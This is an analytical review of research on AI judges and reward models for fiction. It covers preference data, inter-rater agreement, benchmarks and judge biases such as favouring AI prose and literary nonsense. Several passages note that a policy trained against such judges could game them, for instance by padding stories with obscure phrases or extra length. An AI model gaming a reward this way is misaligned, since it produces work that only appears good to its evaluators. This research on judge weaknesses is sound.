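Even a judge with no position bias can be inconsistent, preferring draft A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen without mistakes in the individual comparisons if the judge considers several qualities. Suppose the drafts rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for plot; B, C, A for dialogue; and C, A, B for the ending. If the judge prefers whichever draft is better on more qualities, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two qualities to one.

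*ELSPR (2025)* notes that even GPT-4 often gives circular verdicts and that changing the prompt has helped little. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found similar patterns whether or not a preference had to meet a minimum margin to count. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o contradicted itself less than a small Llama model. Asking the judges to reason before answering made circular verdicts more common but also made the judges more accurate.

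Win rates handle circular preferences fairly well. If draft A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, then A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3 and D has 0, so those three tie. In a knockout tournament, the winner would depend on the draw. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a circle, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Votes, paid judgements and edits

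Every method so far assumes that someone's preferences are worth learning. For writing, these preferences mostly come from online votes, people hired to compare texts, or experts' edits.

Reader votes are a plentiful and free source of preference judgements. LitBench takes its data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues collected 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. They excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead.

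The popular story was still the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they skipped this step, the reward model usually chose the longer story. Its accuracy on the balanced test pairs levelled off at 70%, even though its training set was much larger.

The filters can't remove everything else that affects a vote. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. They also note that people upvote for social reasons and that Reddit's users skew male and educated. A policy trained on these votes might learn to end the lighthouse story with a joke.

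A test with new stories suggests that the votes may reveal little about other readers' preferences. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories the reward model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance, but the reward model's margin is still small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

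With paid annotators, a developer can choose who reads the texts and what they compare, but experts are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three short texts, or about $3.33 per comparison. At that rate, labelling a training set the size of LitBench's would cost about $146,000, and probably more because LitBench's stories are longer. Annotators may also have to choose between two bad texts, and that label doesn't show the model what good writing looks like.

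Preference judgements can come from expert edits. The LAMP corpus, which Chakrabarty and colleagues used for training, contains 1,282 AI-written paragraphs and expert writers' edited versions of them. In one, the editor cut a phrase comparing the rhythm of the rain to the narrator's heartbeat. Each pair supplies a preference for the edited version over the original, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. Because the content stays almost the same, the preference shows fairly precisely which habits of style the expert disliked. But a model can't learn much about plot from edits to a paragraph, or about whether an ending follows from the opening.

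### The Writing Quality Benchmark

To test whether judges recognize good writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into 4,729 comparisons.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Source of the preference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Experts | 144 |
| LAMP-test | AI paragraphs, some with edits by AI or people | Professional writers | 1,206 |
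| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and students imitating them | Assumed in favor of the author | 300 |
| Synthetic Mirror | Published paragraphs and AI versions of them | Assumed in favor of the published text | 1,120 |
| LM Arena | AI responses | Members of the public | 1,959 |

All except LM Arena include each pair in both orders. The overall score is the plain average of the five accuracies, so guessing would score 50%.

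General-purpose models did poorly. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, DeepSeek-R1 46.0% and o1 51.7%. GPT-4o did worst on Synthetic Mirror, where it chose the published paragraph only 7.5% of the time. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's overall score to 54.3%. The best general model, o3, reached 64.3%, slightly below the 65.0% scored by Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text with no training in literary quality. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current judges perform.

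Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained their own reward models on 1,000 LAMP paragraphs and their edited versions. The best was a small model trained both to choose between two paragraphs and to predict the experts' quality scores, which scored 74.3%. Training on quality scores alone worked better than training on preferences alone (73.4% versus 67.7%).

The overall score overstates how well the trained model judges writing, however, because it includes Synthetic Mirror, where a judge only has to spot which text is AI-written and the model was right 99.8% of the time. Without that dataset its average falls to 67.9%, compared with 63.5% for o3. On LM Arena it scored 51.0%, no better than guessing. The public's preferences may be noisier, or they may differ from those of the experts who edited the training data. Li and colleagues' later reward model reached 65.2% on this part of the benchmark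 after training on a much broader set of preferences.

The check with professional writers is more encouraging. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Fine-tuned versions of the same models then produced 20 edits of each draft, and the reward model scored them. Nine writers ranked the original draft, a random edit and the edit the reward model scored highest, with three writers judging each set. The original drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random edits 2.09 and the highest-scoring edits 1.58, where 1 is best. Random edits were only slightly better than the originals, so most of the gain came from using the reward model to choose the edit.

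Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. GRPO would often have to learn from the smaller score gaps, since the drafts in a group tend to be similar.

This experiment tested the reward model only on finished texts, not as a reward in training.

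### Pairs with a known order

An easier way to get preferences is to make one text worse on purpose. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Coarse to Fine* by removing requirements from the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a lighthouse story in the first person, under 500 words, with a storm, a letter and no rescue. A model writes one story from the full prompt, another with one requirement removed, and so on until only one requirement remains. Stories written from prompts with fewer requirements should meet fewer of the original ones.

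WEval, a test for reward models, contains 550 prompts with five responses each, all written by DeepSeek-R1. It measures how closely a judge's ranking of the responses matches their known order. WRL, the accompanying training method, uses the same technique to create pairs for training a Bradley-Terry reward model, then trains a policy on the reward model's scores.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked all five responses correctly for 78.0% of the prompts, compared with 79.4% for human annotators and 60.9% for the same base model when it was only prompted to judge. A prompted model ten times as large reached 78.7%, so the main benefit of training was getting similar accuracy from a much smaller model.

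The policy also improved. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 57.0 to 64.4 on WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing, and from 53.0 to 59.0 on the benchmark's literature and art section. Training with the prompted small judge raised the overall score to 62.1. The gain was much smaller for a stronger starting model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 74.9 to 76.2.

However, the known order ranks drafts by how well they follow the prompt, and a story that leaves out the letter may be better than one that includes it. A reward model trained this way learns to check whether a draft does what the prompt asked, which is useful for a business report but covers only a small part of what makes a story good.

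### Comparisons or rubrics

The case for comparisons is that they are easier to make than scores. A judge that can't decide whether a story deserves a 7 or an 8 may still be able to pick the better of two stories. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on all pairs scored 46.3 on a research-report benchmark after one pass through the data, compared with 42.8 for the best policy trained on pointwise scores. After a second pass, the best pointwise policy had caught up, scoring 50.7 to the all-pairs policy's 50.6. Each figure comes from a single run, and the same model was the judge in both training and the final test, so I read this as modest support for comparisons.

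Rubrics are better than comparisons for finding out what went wrong. If a draft loses all seven of its comparisons, its win rate of 0 doesn't show whether the problem was the dialogue or the ending. As a compromise, Yang et al. and Zhang et al. both give the judge a rubric of what to look for while it compares drafts, but the reward still records only wins.

Win rates within a group also can't measure progress. Every win for one draft is a loss for another, so the average is always one half, however good the stories are. Yang and colleagues therefore tracked training progress with a separate benchmark instead of the reward curve. For stories, a developer could compare the policy's latest drafts with a fixed set of drafts from the starting model.

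## Experiments with human readers: how far people agree

When readers disagree about which story is better, a judge that stands in for them can't agree with them all. How often two readers prefer the same story therefore limits how accurate any judge can be.

### Measuring agreement

Two readers who choose at random will still agree some of the time. Studies of inter-rater agreement (how far people judging the same texts reach the same verdicts) usually allow for this by reporting kappa:

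kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers compare 100 pairs of lighthouse stories and choose the same story in 70 of them. If each picks the first story half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Now suppose they answer a yes/no question about 100 stories. Each says yes to 90, and they agree on 88. They would agree on about 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.33, even though they agree more often than in the first example. Fleiss kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Kappa values from about 0.4 to 0.6 are usually considered moderate agreement.

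Disagreement among readers limits how accurate a judge can be. Suppose that in every pair, 82% of readers prefer the more popular story. Two readers picked at random then agree about 70% of the time, as in the first example. Even a judge that always chooses the popular story, which is the best strategy, will disagree with 18% of readers. If readers are more evenly split on some pairs than on others, the maximum accuracy is even lower for the same kappa. A judge can score higher against a panel's majority vote, because the vote leaves out the minority's choices.

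### How much people agree about writing

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, searched published research for measurements of how far people agree when they apply criteria for judging stories, jokes, news pages, peer reviews and other texts. In their main search, they found measurements for 679 criteria. Agreement was high (0.80 or more) for 4% of these criteria, moderate (0.40 to 0.79) for 43% and low for 53%.

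These figures are rough because many of the studies had people rate a whole story or manuscript instead of the specific criterion, and a single study of fiction supplied 131 of the 357 low results. Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of question. In a separate search on 65 other criteria, Spangher and colleagues found that three trained coders deciding whether a television scene contained parody reached 0.82 on a measure similar to kappa, while three comedians rating the originality of 240 jokes reached 0.19.

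Those 131 low results come from the 14 yes/no tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues modelled on the Torrance tests of creative thinking from psychology. They took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Three experts read each group of four stories without knowing who had written them.

The average kappa was 0.41, but agreement varied widely between questions. It was lowest, at 0.27, on whether the story was coherent and on whether it balanced scenes with summary. It was highest, at 0.66, on whether the theme was original and whether the story had subtext. Readers probably agreed more about subtext because the test clearly separated the *New Yorker* stories, which passed 89% of the time, from the AI stories, which passed 3% to 11% of the time.

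Published stories passed nearly three times as many tests as stories by the best of the three models. This gap probably helps explain why the experts agreed so well on how many tests a story passed. They would probably agree less about a policy's drafts for one prompt, because those drafts tend to be similar.

The three models also served as judges on the tests. Their average kappa with the experts' majority verdicts was between −0.01 and 0.04, about what chance would produce. Disagreement among the experts can't explain this, because their agreement with each other was moderate, far above zero. The models date from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

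Experts sometimes agree much more closely. In *Planning Beyond Text* (2026), which tests a method of generating stories, five professional screenwriters reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.688. A figure for expert agreement about fiction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the texts.

### The MFA imitation experiment

Expert and lay readers can be compared fairly only if they read the same texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had both groups read passages by 28 writers, all but one of whom had completed or were taking a master of fine arts (MFA) degree. Each passage was 200 to 450 words long and imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Marilynne Robinson. For each passage, the writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and an account of what should happen in the passage.

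GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same brief. In a second condition, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage to be imitated. Three of the 28 writers and five lay readers then compared each human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which. Writers never judged their own work, and the majority in each group decided the result.

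| Share of pairs in which the majority chose the human passage | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned models, writing quality | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The experts' preference reversed once the model was fine-tuned on the author's books. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that lay readers consistently preferred AI writing, but the table supports this only for fine-tuned models. When the models were only prompted, lay readers slightly preferred the AI's writing for quality and the human's for style.

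*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the same experiment, with the same 28 writers, 50 authors, numbers of pairs and ethics approval, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The current version of the 2025 paper has 516 lay readers instead of 131, with about 20 reading each pair. Their lean toward prompted AI on quality is statistically clear, but they still show no preference on style. The 2025 paper also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

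Majority voting overstates how much the experts agreed. The odds ratios in the 2025 paper imply that an individual expert preferred the human passage to a prompted model's on quality about 73% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the majority of three. The experts' kappa on quality was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. In the larger lay sample, it was only 0.08 and 0.12. At a kappa of 0.08, no judge could match individual readers' choices much more than 65% of the time, so 65% accuracy on such data might already be the best possible.

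Readers also explained their choices. Lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and one complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and quoted the passage more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and what a particular image contributed.

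The experts disliked the AI passages partly because of their recognizable AI style. In the 2025 paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every passage through Pangram, the commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among the prompted models' passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram flagged more confidently, while lay readers' choices showed little such pattern. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link for experts, so most of what put them off remains unidentified.

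The human writers were at some disadvantage because they had to write in someone else's voice, so beating them here is a narrower achievement than beating them when they write their own fiction.

### Why studies of AI stories conflict

Some studies find that readers prefer AI fiction, and others find that they overwhelmingly reject it. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that the readers explain much of the difference. They combined five datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. Four of the datasets show how far the results can diverge:

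| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | How often readers preferred the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Synopses by average writers | Synopses by a small model | 58% |
| Literature students | Five short stories | Stories by 12 models | 23% |
| Literary critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | Synopses by GPT-4 | 13% |
| Writers, teachers and literary agents | *New Yorker* stories | The Torrance-style study's AI stories | 2% |

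Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a simple model that used the differences in these features between two texts to predict which one the reader would rate higher. They then looked at which features most affected each model's predictions.

The readers fell into two groups that roughly matched expertise, even though the method had no information about anyone's background. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most to the first group, who were mostly lay readers. The second group were mostly experts, and the important features for them were the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment.

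The conflicting results are weaker evidence than they seem that business students and critics judge differently, because the two groups read different texts. The students compared a small model's synopses with those of average writers, while the critics compared GPT-4 with an accomplished novelist. Given the students' texts, the critics might also have preferred the small model. The MFA experiment is better evidence that readers differ, because its experts and lay readers saw the same pairs.

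The choice of human texts matters. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 AI stories with 100 human stories posted on r/WritingPrompts, rather than stories from *The New Yorker*. Human raters found a statistically significant difference on only 2 of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and favored the AI stories on both. An AI judge favored the AI stories on all 11.

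### Whose taste to train on

A developer has to decide whose judgements the reward should reproduce. In the MFA experiment, experts agreed with each other far more closely than lay readers did, so a developer would need fewer labels to learn experts' preferences. Experts may also notice faults that become annoying only with wide reading. In the Torrance-style study, one expert complained that "inky sky" and "etched" kept turning up in different stories.

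But experts may agree partly because they share an education. The MFA writers all lived in the United States, most were trained in similar programs, and the same people wrote the human passages and judged them. A model trained on their verdicts could write stories that please other MFA graduates but few readers outside that group.

If the model is for the general public, the case for using popular taste rather than expert taste is stronger. Most of the model's readers will have no training in fiction, and agreement among experts is a weak reason to overrule them. Lay readers have a low kappa, but averaging 20 of them per pair can reveal a majority preference that three would miss. However, that majority might reward prose that flows and is easy to follow, which a policy can learn to write without getting any better at character or plot.

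An average can also suit many readers badly. Suppose 60% of readers prefer ornate prose and 40% prefer plain. A Bradley-Terry model trained on their pooled votes would score the ornate lighthouse story about 0.4 points higher. GRPO then divides out the size of that gap, so the policy could learn to write ornate prose for everyone.

A reader-specific judge would avoid this by scoring the same draft differently for different people, but it would need enough judgments from each person to learn their taste. Many of the readers in Marco and colleagues' datasets had judged only a few texts, and a new user will have judged none. Low agreement could also come from careless reading instead of stable differences in taste, in which case a personal judge would have little to learn. Showing people the same pair of texts twice, some weeks apart, would help distinguish the two explanations.

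In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) suggest that researchers use theories of narrative to develop measures of individual attributes, rather than search for a single measure of narrative quality. Users could then ask for the attributes they want, but someone would still have to judge how well a story achieved them.

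Expert judgements seem the most practical starting point because each label carries more information. The developer should then describe the model as trained on expert taste, and check separately whether other readers like it.

### Short passages and untrained-on preferences

The MFA passages were at most 450 words long, and the brief supplied the events. Readers could judge a writer's control of voice and style from them, but could tell little about whether the writer could invent a plot or bring it to a satisfying end. The Torrance-style study used complete stories, and several of its experts named the endings as a weakness of the AI stories. But each judgment of a complete story took an expert about half an hour and cost $20, so judging one GRPO group of 16 drafts once would cost $320.

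Readers in the MFA experiment also didn't know which passages came from a model, though in ordinary life they might. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested whether knowing makes a difference by labelling short fiction as human-written, labelling it as AI-written or giving it no label. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, and the differences were not statistically significant. The test used only two stories, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

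More importantly for training, none of these experiments used the readers' preferences as a reward, so the passages they compared had not been optimized to please them. The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned by imitating books, so its success with experts is no evidence that a model that predicts experts' preferences would stay reliable when another model is trained to maximize its scores.

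## Tests of AI judges on fixed texts

Researchers test AI judges on fixed texts by counting how often a judge agrees with people, or by changing one thing about a text, such as its vocabulary or the author's name, to see whether the verdict changes.

Measuring agreement shows whether a judge's verdicts carry any information about people's preferences, but not what the judge responds to. If people tend to prefer stories with more dialogue, a judge that only counts quotation marks will agree with them fairly often. Changing one feature of a text while keeping everything else the same can show whether that feature affects the verdict. But researchers can only test the changes they think of, and a judge may react strongly to a change that no policy would make.

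Both kinds of test are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them when a new model comes out. Neither uses texts from a policy trained against the judge being tested, so high agreement doesn't guarantee good results in training.

### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, with a human preference for each pair. The benchmark, built with ByteDance and the open-source community M-A-P, is meant to test taste separately from the ability to spot errors. Ordinary tests of reward models mix the two, because the worse answer often contains a factual mistake or ignores the instructions.

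Two creative writing instructors outlined the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. The prompts cover 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and meeting minutes. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response and the scores differed by at least one point.

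The preferred English texts in these pairs average 2.91 and the rejected ones 1.60, so a typical pair compares a publishable text with one that is competent at best. Drafts in a GRPO group would usually be closer in quality.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Generative reward models scored 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current reward models mainly detect errors, and that judging taste may require a model to reason before it scores.

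Some judges did much better than chance despite the low averages. A judge that guessed on all 1,200 pairs would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. In English, the scalar model RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%, and the prompted judges Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 65.7% and 68.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1%, although it was the best general-purpose model on the Writing Quality Benchmark. Some judges clearly share part of these annotators' taste, but a good result on another benchmark doesn't reliably show which ones do.

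Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much a model's accuracy varies by genre. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 61.5% on Chinese role-playing but 18.2% on Chinese poetry. However, nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that the benchmark has only about 11 Chinese poetry pairs and that AceMath got two of them right. A judge guessing at random would score that low about once in 30 attempts, and the benchmark covers 21 models and 16 combinations of genre and language, so a few such scores are to be expected.

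The results on English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. There are only about 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%. Independent guesses would rarely produce this result, so the judges probably have shared preferences in scripts that differ from the annotators'.

### Checking the 81.8% result

The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The other two generative reward models scored much lower. Xu and colleagues reran two of the three while testing Rubric-ARM, and the top model's score fell by 22 points.

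| Generative reward model | English | Chinese | English, in Xu and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% | not run |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% | 57.4% |

The top model's accuracy on fiction fell from 89.6% to 60.0%. It is unclear which figure is right. A difference in the prompt or in how a program extracted the verdicts might explain the gap. But the lower score is much closer to those of the other models, and Rubric-ARM, the best judge in Xu and colleagues' comparison, scored only a few points higher.

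The scalar models' results also seem to contain an error. In seven of the eight genres, AceMath-7B, which Nvidia built for mathematics, has the same English score as Skywork-Gemma-27B, a general reward model nearly four times its size. In the eighth they differ by one point, yet their averages are the same to one decimal place. One set of scores is probably a copy of the other.

These two problems remove most of the benchmark's evidence that reasoning helps judges. Replacing the 81.8% with the rerun score and dropping both suspect rows gives English averages of 59.7% for generative models and 57.9% for scalar ones. That leaves only two scalar models, so the comparison doesn't show that the two types are equally good.

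The pairs are also less well matched for length than the paper's abstract suggests. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because some of the preferred texts are very long. The standard deviation of length is 1,802 words for preferred texts and 593 for rejected ones. A judge might therefore gain some accuracy by simply choosing the longer text.

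### Judges from 2026

Newer models have not done noticeably better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They showed each judge every pair in both orders, with and without a rubric, and averaged its accuracy over the two orders.

| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rubric | Pairs on which the verdict changed with the order |
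|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

With so few pairs, a judge that picked at random and kept its choice in both orders would often score from 44% to 56%, so most of the differences between judges could be noise. One of the smaller and older models scored best, so general ability doesn't seem to make a model agree with these annotators.

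The rubric barely changed the average across the eight setups (including Qwen3-32B without reasoning), which was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. On a set of research reports in the same study, rubrics raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges do better when the task has explicit criteria. The annotators of WritingPreferenceBench were asked to reward originality and flair, and a rubric may not help a judge much with those qualities.

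The effect of order is surprising because Lukassen and colleagues found that language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when two answers about mathematics or science were swapped. A judge may be less sure which of two long creative texts is better, and so be swayed more often by their order.

A judge's accuracy can also look worse than it is if its verdicts often change with the order of the texts. Each pair where this happens adds half a point to the judge's score, because the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of pairs, which contributed 31 percentage points to its total of 58.4%. The other 27.4 points came from the remaining 38% of pairs, so it was right on about 72% of those (27.4/38), assuming it never declared a tie. The same calculation gives Kimi-K2.6 only about 57% on the pairs where its verdict stayed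 the same.

Kimi's verdicts were the most consistent but barely reflected the annotators' taste. DeepSeek's verdicts might be more useful in training if the developer counted every changed verdict as a tie, although the 72% figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

### A preference for AI writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing more highly than other readers would. It is a concern in RLAIF because the policy and the judge may be the same model or come from the same model family. A judge can also favor AI writing in general, including writing by unrelated models.

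Tutone and colleagues found this broader preference when they compared Reddit stories with AI stories. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI judge gave the human stories 4.90 and the AI stories 5.00. Authorship was hidden from both the people and the judge.

The paper calls this self-preference, but the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote none of the stories. They came from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the policy may therefore not avoid the problem.

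The comparison with human readers has some weaknesses. The 115 participants gave 441 ratings, or about two per story. Most were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, which may have given them some of the style of AI writing and made them harder to tell apart from the AI stories.

Language models tend to write predictable prose, and the judge's preference may arise because it rewards text that it can easily predict. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, and is low when the model assigns high probability to each next word. Tutone and colleagues found that texts with lower perplexity received higher scores from the judge on all 11 qualities. The relationship was moderately strong even for originality and novelty, where one might expect less predictable text to score higher.

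People also rated more predictable stories slightly higher, with a correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and effectiveness. The judge's preference may therefore be partly for prose that is easier to read.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* provides evidence against one version of this explanation, in which post-training leads models to prefer AI writing by making them favor predictable stories. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, does make a model's own stories more predictable, but the study found that it barely increased a model's preference for predictable stories. The judges were always given stories from other model families, so the result applies to predictable writing in general and provides little evidence about how models judge their own work.

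A judge's preference for AI writing over human writing has no direct effect within a GRPO group, because the policy wrote every draft. It becomes harmful if the judge also prefers the drafts that sound most like AI. The preference would also distort a final test that compares the policy's stories with published ones, since the policy could appear to beat human authors without having improved.

### A ceiling of perfect scores

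Tutone and colleagues' judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and overall creativity. GRPO learns from differences in reward between drafts, so it would learn nothing if any of these scores were used as the reward. The judge's scores for the human stories varied, so a developer who tested the judge only on human writing might not notice the problem.

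Adding up the scores for all 11 qualities would not necessarily help. On the AI stories, almost all the variation was in usefulness, which averaged 4.07. If the qualities varied independently, usefulness would account for about 85% of the variance in the total. To score usefulness, the judge has to decide whether the story is a valid response to the prompt, but the judge's template includes only the story. A policy trained on the total would therefore get most of its feedback from usefulness scores, which the judge had no means of determining.

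The scale's wording probably contributed to the ceiling effect. A 5 required only "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality, and a competent story can easily provide clear evidence of fluency. Reserving the top score for exceptional work might spread the scores out.

But a wider spread of scores is useful only if it reflects differences readers care about. The judge's scores varied for the human stories, and their rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Each story had only about two human ratings, so even an excellent judge would have fallen well short of 1. Still, the judge did best on elaboration, which partly depends on the amount of detail, and did no better than chance on surprise.

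### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, tested how OpenAI's models respond to language that merely sounds literary. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate the versions' literary quality out of 10.

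Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently gave higher ratings to near-meaningless versions of a text, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star. One version that scored well included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The effect persisted when the models' reasoning was switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument also raised the models' ratings of it in some cases and lowered them in others.

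Heilig knew what he had added to each version, so the higher ratings must come from the added language and not from a better plot or character. An agreement test could not show the cause as clearly. However, the texts were only a few sentences long. A judge reading a whole story has other things to consider and might penalize a page of such prose for making no sense.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who took no part in the research, told AFP that the effect could "short circuit" a model's judgement. But he doubted that people are so different from models, since almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots. Asking human readers to rate the same sentences would help test this. Some readers admire obscure prose, particularly if they think a respected author wrote it.

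The blind spot would be a problem in training even if people share it, because a policy could learn to put phrases like "fluorescent hum" in every lighthouse story. Shevlin also warned that processes with little human oversight are open to exploitation, such as academic journals using language models to review submissions.

Heilig points out that AI companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work, so a bias could pass from one version to the next. A judge with this taste may have helped to shape GPT-5's own prose, but this is conjecture. The experiment tested the models as judges and provides no evidence about which rewards OpenAI used for fiction. A model could also acquire both its style and its taste from the same training data, without any judge.

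Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT was calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognize them. If so, the published phrases are no longer a fair test, and researchers need new ones to check whether the underlying weakness remains.

### Changing only the author

A label can change a judge's verdict without any change to the text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style.

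Some saw no information about the authors, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

| How often judges chose GPT-4's version | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People and AI models both favored the passage labeled as human-written. Compared with correct labels, reversed labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. All 13 models showed a stronger bias than the human average. The fairly small effect on people may explain why *Know Your Author* did not detect one.

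The bias persisted when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so it did not depend on Queneau's fame. It persisted even when the labels credited "an award-winning AI". It also was not limited to GPT-4. When 14 models each judged passages written by all 14, reversing the labels raised the share choosing the AI version by 25.8 percentage points.

One of the styles is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, here "e". The English translation of Queneau's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The AI models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs with correct labels and in 63.9% with reversed ones. One model praised it for leaving out "e" throughout. People chose it less often when the labels were reversed, 18.2% of the time compared with 38.7%, although each of these figures comes from fewer than 40 judgements.

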